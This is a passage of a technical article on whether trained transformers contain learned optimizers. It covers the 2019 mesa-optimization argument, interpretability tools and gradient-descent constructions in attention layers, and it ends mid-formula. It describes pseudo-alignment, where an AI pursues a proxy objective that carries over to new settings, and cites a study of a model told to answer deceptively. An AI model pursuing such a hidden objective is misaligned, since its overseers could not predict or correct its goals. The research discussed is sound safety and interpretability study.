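# Searching for learned optimization algorithms inside trained transformers

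## The claim being tested, and how researchers look inside a network

Training a neural network may produce mesa-optimization, or learned optimization, in which the network itself runs an optimization algorithm when it processes an input, searching for an answer that scores well by some internal standard. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), taking "mesa" from a Greek word for "below" as a contrast to "meta". They argued that such networks could be hard to make safe. The idea was speculative, and they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also warned that people understood the insides of networks too poorly to tell whether any given one was a mesa-optimizer.

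Tools for looking inside a network have improved a good deal since 2019. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes and how, have reported finding updates resembling gradient descent, searches through trees, and plans made several words ahead. Most of these reports concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. How far they support the 2019 claim depends on exactly what the claim was and on how much researchers can establish with these tools.

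### What counts as an optimizer

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly measures how bad the network's outputs are (the loss), works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size.

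Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function, and if the system explicitly represents that function. Gradient descent qualifies, since it searches through settings of the weights. So does a planning program that compares possible plans. The definition comes apart into four conditions, which a researcher can test separately:

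1. There is a space of candidates, such as possible moves, routes, sentences or parameter settings.
2. The system contains an explicit representation of an objective, something that gives candidates better or worse scores.
3. A process inside the system searches the candidates by means of that objective.
4. The result of the search determines what the system outputs.

The definition only implies the last condition, but the paper relies on it throughout, because an internal search that did not affect the output would not be dangerous. A network can meet some of the conditions and miss others. For example, it might represent the move it will make three turns from now without having compared it with any alternative. It might also compare two routes in its early layers but then produce its answer without using that comparison.

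The 2019 paper also uses "search" more broadly than most work on games and path-finding, where the word usually means generating several candidates, scoring them and choosing by score. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search too, although it repeatedly improves a single candidate. They conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and whether theirs is usable is still disputed.

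All four conditions concern what happens inside the system. A bottle cap, an example the paper takes from Daniel Filan, reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and picked one that holds water. Similarly, training has optimized image classifiers for low error, but they generally do no optimizing themselves.

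In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition could not rest on behaviour. Two networks can give the same answers on every training input, one by searching for answers that meet an objective and the other by applying rules of thumb, yet they may act quite differently on new inputs. An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs unlike those in training, gives some evidence of which method a network uses, because rules fitted to the training data often fail where a general algorithm would keep working. That evidence is indirect, since a good enough set of rules can generalise as well.

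The base optimizer is the training process, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select weights. If the resulting network also meets the definition of an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its own candidates is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer happened to find that gave good performance in training, and no programmer writes it down. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the network by the algorithm it runs and does not refer to a separate agent inside it.

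Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Formally, the behavioural objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed actions, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap, though knowing this is not useful. A system has a mesa-objective only if it runs a search guided by that objective.

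### Why it seemed likely, and why it seemed dangerous

A toy case from the paper illustrates the safety argument. Suppose a programmer trains an agent to navigate mazes and rewards it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a blue door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the second outcome pseudo-alignment. It troubled them because the agent's ability carries over to the new setting while the objective does not. They call the task of making a mesa-objective match the base objective the inner alignment problem. They also worried that, even if the two match, a system might run a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended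 it to have.

The authors assume one link in this argument without establishing it. The danger comes from a system that pushes coherently in an unsafe direction, and they suppose that internal search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network might therefore search and pose none of this danger, or pursue an objective coherently without any search, so finding search in a network is weaker evidence about safety than one might hope.

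They did give reasons to expect it. Measure optimization power in bits, each bit being one halving of the space of possible policies. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that the base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend. Building a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own, on the spot, costs $f(x)$ of them. The remainder goes into ready-made responses, and the base optimizer has to spread these over all $N$ situations, whereas the network can direct all of its own $x$ bits at the situation in front of it. Each situation then receives

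$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. As $N$ grows the first term dwindles and the second does not, so a base optimizer that maximises the total will favour networks that do their own optimizing. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, which seems fair, but it explains their choice of examples. Chess has far too many positions for ready-made responses. If an ordinary reinforcement-learning network could learn to play it well, they wrote, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They also named a pressure in the other direction: search takes computing time, so anything that limits the running time of a network favours precomputed heuristics.

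None of the paper's examples was a clear case of an optimizer that arose in training without being designed. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that searches a tree of predicted future states, is an optimizer because its designers built the search in. Universal Planning Networks likewise had gradient descent built in. The paper's examples of learned optimization were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. Researchers had trained some of these across many varied tasks, found that they adapted to new tasks without retraining, and concluded that the networks must be running a learning procedure of their own. They may well be right, but they inferred the mechanism from behaviour, and by the paper's own standard this cannot show that a network is an optimizer.

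### What a transformer does with its input

Transformers have no state of the recurrent kind, and their parts are unusually easy to separate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set out the standard picture. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them:

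$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the vectors partway through the layer, after the attention output has been added. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwriting it, a researcher can treat the final result as a sum and examine what each component contributed.

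Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others by taking dot products, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the residual stream at the query's position. Loosely, the query describes what information is relevant to its position, the key describes what information is available at its position, and the value is what gets copied across. The other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

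A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with the weights fixed. A language model predicts the next token in each forward pass, so generating longer text takes one pass per token. The number of layers is fixed, so a search inside a single forward pass has to fit into that many successive steps.

A transformer can improve at a task using examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, after a few English words, each followed by its French translation, a language model will translate the next one. The best-understood mechanism of this sort is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, the network should predict C. An earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, a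 later head, called the induction head, has a query that matches this information, so it attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. The pair looks up the next token without comparing candidates or scoring them against an objective, so in-context learning is not by itself evidence of an internal optimizer.

### Reading information out

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to extract one piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. For example, to test whether a language model encodes which words are nouns, a researcher records the activations $h$ at some layer for thousands of words, labels each word by hand, and fits a simple function, typically the linear function $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, from activations to labels. If the probe then labels new words correctly, the information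 was present at that layer.

Probes matter here because two of the four conditions are about what a network represents, namely the candidates and the objective. But a powerful enough probe may mislead by computing the answer itself from whatever information it finds, or by picking up something merely correlated with the answer, such as how common a word is. The usual checks are to keep the probe simple and to train a second one on random labels, which shows how much any probe could extract. Barez and colleagues point out a worse problem, which improving the probe can't fix. Activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A successful probe therefore shows that the researcher can extract the information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

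### Intervening on the computation

To find out what the network uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. The crudest way is ablation, removing or zeroing a component to see what the network can no longer do. When researchers ablated induction heads in small attention-only transformers, in-context learning got worse, which is good evidence that the heads were responsible for it.

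Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the weaknesses of ablation. An activation carries many kinds of information at once, and zeroing it destroys them all. Zero is also not a neutral value, so many researchers substitute the component's average activation. Networks can also compensate for ablation, in some cases through a backup component that is idle until the main one is ablated. One study they cite found that backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, making an important component look much less important than it was.

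Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with the one from a run on another input, to measure what that activation contributes to the difference between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information travels. The choice of prompts determines which information is traced. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language of the text, but not which components recall landmarks.

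The direction of the patch matters too. Copying an activation from a normal run into one where a changed prompt has disrupted the behaviour tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can give different answers. If the behaviour needs components A and B together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring A alone does nothing. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect. A patching result also holds only for the kinds of prompt used in the test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions in this field, adds that a patch might activate a pathway that the network does not normally use.

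Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probing and activation patching gave conflicting results on the same network. They trained a 12-layer transformer to count the squares and rectangles in simple images. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90 percent accuracy from the activations at image regions containing objects. Replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. The network takes its answer from a separate summary token, and by that stage attention had apparently stopped carrying information from the objects to it. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only poorly from the object positions, yet moving the activation of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image, at a position where both images had an object, changed the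 answer from one to two. The model is small and the task artificial, but the results show that accurate probing is neither sufficient nor necessary for concluding that a network uses the information.

Patching most directly tests the fourth condition, whether an internal result determines the output. It provides much less evidence about the third. If changing the representation of a future move changes the present move, the network uses that representation but may have produced it without comparing alternatives.

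### Tracing how the parts connect

Evidence that a network performs search has to come from the steps between its input and output. To study those steps, researchers try to map circuits, which are the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour, along with the connections between them. Single neurons make poor parts for such a map because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore first break the activations down into features, patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to one recognisable concept. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced methods for building circuits out of such features. These feature circuits are graphs that show how interpretable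 features causally affect one another and the output.

Features also allow a finer test of what a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Of the 100 features that most closely matched the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features from this overlap flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that matched only the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 percent for the overlap and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The probe's features therefore had some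 effect on the answer, but they were a poor guide to what drove it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example of a feature circuit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the circuit, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. This suggested that the model was using the state as an intermediate step rather than relying only on a memorised pairing of Dallas and Austin. The researchers then tested this in the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing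 the state and getting the matching capital is much stronger evidence that the model uses this step than detecting "Texas" with a probe would have been.

Feature circuits have their own limits. Lindsey and colleagues trace them through a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original, and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. More than one circuit can account for the same behaviour when the parts are whole heads and layers, and according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), nobody yet knows whether the same is true of circuits made of features. For the question of search, the most important limit may be that the method of Lindsey and colleagues takes the original model's attention patterns as given. The graphs can trace what information moved between positions, but they don't explain why the network attended where it did. If a transformer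 compares candidates by attending to one and passing over another, the graph would leave out that comparison.

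## How an attention layer can carry out gradient descent

Gradient descent counts as search under the 2019 definition, so a network that ran it on the contents of its input would be a good candidate for a mesa-optimizer. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues chose the weights of a single attention layer by hand and proved that one pass through it changes the network's prediction by exactly as much as one step of gradient descent would. The layer uses linear self-attention, which omits the softmax function.

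The task is linear regression. Each input contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a query $x$ whose $y$ the network must predict. Within an input, one linear rule relates every $y$ to its $x$, but the rule changes between inputs, so the network cannot store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples. This makes the task a simple case of in-context learning.

### From the gradient to an attention sum

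An ordinary program for this task would keep a linear model $\hat{y} = Wx$ and measure its error on the examples by the squared loss

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

Differentiating gives the gradient, and a step of size $\eta$ against it, starting from weights $W_0$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

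The program only wants the weights in order to make a prediction for the query, and that prediction changes by

$$\Delta W x = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x) .$$

Each term is a vector belonging to example $i$ multiplied by the dot product of that example's input with the query. Linear attention computes sums of just this kind. To a token $e_j$, a linear attention head adds

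$$P \sum_i (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j),$$

where $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ produce the keys, queries and values, and the projection matrix $P$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The two sums match if the keys and queries pick out the inputs, the values are the model's errors, and $P$ supplies the factor $\eta/N$.

To arrange this, von Oswald and colleagues pack each example into a single token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The query token is $(x, -W_0 x)$, with the negative of the initial prediction in the place of the missing $y$. The matrices are

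$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

With these weights, the layer leaves the $x$ part of every token unchanged and adds $-\Delta W x_j$ to the $y$ part. The query token's $y$ part goes from $-W_0 x$ to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$, and multiplying this by $-1$ gives the updated prediction.

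The sign convention lets the same matrices serve the examples and the query. The layer changes each example's target $y_j$ to $y_j - \Delta W x_j$, subtracting what the step has already accounted for. The old weights have the same loss on these new targets as the updated weights have on the original targets. The next layer therefore receives a regression problem in the same format, and a stack of $K$ such layers takes $K$ steps. Only the examples should supply keys and values. With one layer and $W_0 = 0$, including the query token does no harm because its value is zero, but a deeper stack needs a mask to exclude it.

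The layer computes only how the gradient step would change each prediction, and the network never stores the updated weights or computes the loss. It is debatable whether this counts as explicitly representing an objective, as the 2019 definition requires.

### A worked example

Suppose the training pairs are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the weight $w$ starts at 0, the query is 3 and the step size is 0.2. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. The loss is $\frac{1}{4}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right]$ and its slope is $\frac{1}{2}(5w - 10)$, which equals $-5$ at $w = 0$. Each gradient step halves the remaining error. The first gives $w = 0 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1$ and a prediction of 3. The slope there is $-2.5$, so the second gives $w = 1.5$ and a prediction of 4.5.

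Now do the first step by attention. The tokens are $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 0)$. The keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3, so the dot products are 3 and 6. Since $W_0 = 0$, the values are just the negatives of the targets, $-2$ and $-4$. The head adds

$$\frac{0.2}{2}\left[3 \times (-2) + 6 \times (-4)\right] = -3$$

to the last entry of the query token, and reversing the sign gives 3, as before. The same calculation at the other two positions lowers their targets to 1 and 2. A second identical layer then starts from those.

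| | First example | Second example | Query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |

The example also shows why the construction drops the softmax. Softmax would turn the dot products 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. If the query doubled to 6, the prediction should double too, but the softmax weights would move only to about 0.00 and 1.00, so the weighted sum of the values would hardly change.

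Softmax attention comes closer to a gradient step as the number of examples grows. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives that, in a long context, the softmax-weighted average tends towards the covariance between inputs and targets multiplied by the query, which is what a gradient step from zero computes. In its experiments, the match was almost exact with a few hundred examples. Its argument that many layers carry out many steps depends on the idealisation that the long-context approximation holds uniformly.

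The construction can also fit curves if an MLP transforms the tokens first, because the attention layer can then take a gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves that one linear attention layer can take one gradient step on the usual loss, cross-entropy, if the classifier's weights start at zero. With zero weights, the classifier gives every class the same probability, so its errors are the true labels minus a constant. The constant shifts the scores of all classes equally, which does not affect the predicted probabilities, and the remaining term is again a plain attention sum.

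### From pairs to sequences

Language models do not receive examples in neat pairs. They train by predicting the next token of a sequence, and von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, adapted the construction to that setting. Their sequences consist of vectors $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and in the simplest case a hidden matrix, new for every sequence, turns each vector into the next, apart from some noise. Any two neighbours then form a training pair, the earlier one as input and the later one as target. At time $t$ the loss over the pairs seen so far is

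$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{2} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the linear model that the network would fit as it reads.

Their Proposition 1 assumes tokens with three parts, $e_t = [\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}]$: an initial prediction, the current vector and the previous one. The weights make $s_{t'-1}$ the key at each earlier position, $s_t$ the query, and $\eta(s_{t'} - \Phi_0 s_{t'-1})$ the value, which is the initial model's error on that pair times the step size. The head adds

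$$\eta \sum_{t'=2}^{t} (s_{t'} - \Phi_0 s_{t'-1})\,(s_{t'-1}^\top s_t) = -\eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\, s_t$$

to the first part of the token, which then holds the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step. This version needs no reversal of sign. All positions take their steps at once, each on the loss over its own past.

For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the same two pairs as the worked example. Because this loss is a sum rather than an average, a step size of 0.1 has the same effect as the earlier 0.2. One step from $\Phi_0 = 0$ gives $\Phi = 1$, which predicts 4 as the next number, but the correct next number is 8.

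An ordinary sequence has only one vector per token, so an earlier layer has to copy $s_{t-1}$ alongside $s_t$. The earlier head of the induction pair does much the same copying. In their first paper, von Oswald and colleagues gave explicit weights for such a head, which finds a token's neighbour through positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence.

Taking several steps is harder for a next-token predictor than with separate pairs, because its causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The target at an early position is therefore corrected using a model fitted to less of the sequence than is available at time $t$. Stacking the layers of Proposition 1 gives a biased algorithm that, according to the paper, is probably slower than ordinary gradient descent. Proposition 2 avoids this problem by preconditioning.

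### Preconditioning

Plain gradient descent converges slowly when the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Suppose the inputs have two independent coordinates, with variances 1 and 1/16. Starting from zero, a step of size 1 gets the first coordinate's weight right but moves the second only a sixteenth of the way. After ten steps, the second weight has covered less than half the distance. A step large enough to fix it quickly would make the first weight diverge. The number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature, as Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* In these constructions, every step requires a layer.

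Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$ that evens out the curvature:

$$w \leftarrow w - A \nabla L(w) .$$

The ideal $A$ for linear regression is the inverse of the curvature matrix $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, if that inverse exists. With this $A$, a single step reaches the exact solution. In the worked example, the curvature is 2.5, so a step size of $1/2.5 = 0.4$ would have reached the weight 2 in one step.

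This ideal matrix depends on the examples, so the network would have to compute it afresh for every input, and one attention layer cannot invert a matrix. The network can manage without the inverse itself, though. Least squares with a small penalty on large weights, of strength $1/\lambda$, predicts

$$\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}^\top z), \qquad z = \Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} s_t ,$$

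which is the attention sum for one gradient step from zero, with $z$ as the query instead of $s_t$. The earlier layers only need to turn $s_t$ into $z$. They can start from $z_0 = s_t$ and repeat

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \alpha\Big[\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'} s_{t'}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big) z_k - s_t\Big],$$

which settles on $z$ if $\alpha$ is small enough. With $\alpha = 1$ this is a truncated Neumann series, a standard approximation to a matrix inverse. The expensive part of each round is the sum of $s_{t'}(s_{t'}^\top z_k)$, and that is another linear attention sum, with $s_{t'}$ as both key and value.

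For the sequence 1, 2, 4 with no penalty and $\alpha = 0.1$, the query 4 becomes 2.4, then 1.6, then 1.2, and approaches 0.8. One gradient step of size 1 with 0.8 as the query gives $(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) \times 0.8 = 8$, the correct continuation. Proposition 2 states that the approximation improves with the number of layers, at every position in parallel, and that the network minimises the penalised loss in the limit of many layers. In this design, nearly all the layers prepare the query, and only the last takes a gradient step on the regression loss. Preparing the query is also an optimization, because the rule for $z_k$ is gradient descent on a quadratic function of $z$.

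### What training arrives at

Everything up to this point concerns weights that somebody chose. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked which weights would give one linear attention layer the lowest average error over random regression tasks with Gaussian inputs. They proved that the best such layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, its preconditioner multiplies the gradient by

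$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. With many examples this is close to $1/\lambda_i$, the ideal value. With few, the second term in the denominator shortens the step, which makes sense because a handful of examples gives a noisy picture of the curvature. For one-dimensional inputs with variance 1, the step size is 1/2 with two examples and approaches 1 as their number grows. Unlike the preconditioner in Proposition 2, this one is part of the layer's weights. It reflects the inputs on which the network trained and takes no account of the examples in front of it.

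Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, independently reached much the same result with noise in the targets. The best single layer takes a plain gradient step if the inputs vary equally in all directions and a preconditioned one otherwise. The best possible predictor for this task is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It requires a matrix inverse, and one linear attention layer can only compute much simpler functions of the inputs. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, rotating the data does not change its distribution, and the paper uses this symmetry to prove that the layer closest to ridge regression on average takes a gradient step.

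They also replaced the linear rule with a nonlinear one, such as a neural network with random weights. The best layer still took one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss. The loss that the layer appears to minimize therefore depends at least as much on what the architecture can express as on the task, so finding a linear-regression step in a network doesn't show that its training data were linear.

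*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues described the optimum without proving that training converges to it. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved convergence for one linear layer. They showed that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum from a particular family of random starting weights. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the final weights match the hand-built construction up to a scaling factor. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves convergence for gradient descent with a constant step size, in a variant of the task where the layer has to output the rule's weights. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the gradient-flow result to softmax attention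 when prompts are long enough.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out how this trained layer behaves outside its training distribution. It still works when the targets are noisy, and even when they are nonlinear it comes close to the best linear predictor. It fails when the input distribution changes. For instance, doubling all the inputs makes the prediction about four times too large, because the preconditioner is still tuned to the old variance. Training a single linear layer on inputs with many different covariances did not fix this. The layer therefore runs a step of a learning algorithm, but one tuned to a particular kind of data.

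The theorems are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that certain weights that make an $L$-layer linear transformer take $L$ preconditioned steps are critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. They did not prove that these weights are the best, and they showed that other critical points can exist. Gatmiry and colleagues proved a stronger result for a single looped layer, where every step shares the same weights. At the global minimum, this model takes many preconditioned steps, and they proved convergence for inputs with equal variance in all directions. But *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) argues that the error they guarantee is no better than what one layer achieves with one step. It proves a tighter result, in which looping beats a single layer from the second pass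 onwards. Gatmiry and colleagues left open the case where each layer has its own weights, as in most transformers.

### Training on next-token prediction

All these theorems describe networks trained on ready-made regression problems, so the task itself favours a learning algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies next-token prediction instead. In its sequences, each coordinate of the vector rotates by its own fixed angle at every step, so its magnitude stays the same. The tokens already pair each vector with its predecessor, so the layer doesn't need the copying stage. The starting weights have the same block structure as the construction in Proposition 1.

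Gradient flow provably converges to one step of gradient descent on the least-squares loss if the first vector of the sequence satisfies a certain condition. Roughly, the condition makes certain averages of products of the vector's coordinates zero, so the weight matrices stay diagonal during training. It holds when the coordinates are independent with mean zero and finite moments, for example when they are independent normal variables with mean zero.

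The resulting mesa-optimizer, as Zheng and colleagues call it, can still predict badly. With a normally distributed first vector and long training sequences, its predictions average one fifth of the true value, however much context it gets at test time. This happens because its single gradient descent step uses the same step size for every sequence. Training sets this to $1/(5\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each coordinate, while the right step size for a given coordinate is one over its own squared magnitude. The predictions are correct if every sequence starts with a vector that has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, but common distributions do not produce such vectors. They suggest that deeper or otherwise more complex models could overcome the limitation.

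They argue that when the condition does not hold, training will not generally lead to a plain gradient step. They prove this only for the case where every sequence starts with a vector of ones. In simulations of that case, the weight matrices developed nonzero entries off the diagonal. This looks more like preconditioned gradient descent, which they conjecture is what training produces. So even in this simple model, the algorithm that training produces depends on a statistical detail of the data.

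### From possible to actual

A construction shows that an architecture can run an algorithm, but not that trained models do. The same architecture can also run other algorithms. Mahankali and colleagues cite constructions in which transformers carry out Newton's method for inverting a matrix, or compute the exact update to a least-squares solution as each example arrives. The theorems about training narrow down which algorithm a model learns, but mostly for a single layer, or one layer in a loop, on synthetic data. For larger networks, researchers have to test this by experiment, and they can use the constructions to decide what to look for. If a trained layer takes a plain gradient step, the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ should be close to a multiple of the identity matrix in the block that handles the inputs. If a next-token predictor works as Propositions 1 and 2 describe, a probe should find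 the previous vector next to the current one after the first layer.

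## What small transformers trained on regression and sequence prediction compute

Most experiments on trained networks use a setup that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained an ordinary softmax transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, only on synthetic problems. In the main experiment, each input listed examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a new random linear rule with 20 input variables.

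On rules that were not in its training data, the network did nearly as well as least squares, the best possible method for this task. Least squares makes no error when given 20 examples, which are just enough to determine the rule. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the best match among the 32 million rules used in training would still give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although its best match would give an error of about 0.5.

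So the network has some method for working out a new rule, and it is more than a single step of plain gradient descent. Starting from zero weights, such a step estimates the rule by averaging the products $y_i x_i$, up to a constant. Garg and colleagues tested this average as a baseline, and it did far worse than the network. The method also depends on the training data. When only 3 of the 20 variables mattered, a network trained on such rules beat least squares and nearly matched Lasso, a standard method for that case that has no closed formula. On small decision trees, with 100 examples, another network had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, had an error of 0.31 even when given only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matter in these trees.

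### A trained layer and a gradient step

To see whether training produces the hand-built attention layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear self-attention on regression tasks with ten examples and ten input variables. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent from zero weights, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the two gave nearly identical predictions. Small changes in the query also changed both predictions in almost the same way, so both methods had produced nearly the same linear model.

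Two methods can agree on outputs and still work differently, so the researchers also examined the weights. Only certain products of the weight matrices affect the output, and after a correction for scale, the trained products visibly matched those in the construction. A layer with the average of the trained and hand-built weights had the same loss as either, which would be surprising if the two worked differently. The trained layer also performed comparably to gradient descent when the researchers applied it repeatedly with a slightly reduced step, although it had run only once per input in training. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, its error rose just as gradient descent's did, because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones.

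This is about as direct as evidence for a mechanism gets, but the mechanism is very simple. One gradient step from zero adds up the targets, weighting each by the dot product of its input with the query, so calling it a search is a stretch. This is clearer in classification. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, trained single attention layers to classify points on a sphere from labelled examples. The linear layer again matched a gradient step. The softmax layer matched a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a linear model to a transformed version of the inputs, with a step size that depends on the context. That step is a vote among the examples in which those nearer the query count for more. Someone who saw the formula without its derivation would probably call it a relative of nearest-neighbour lookup. Evidence for a learned optimizer therefore has to come from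 networks with several layers.

### Several layers

Stacks of linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. In the same study, von Oswald and colleagues could account for this with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top ,$$

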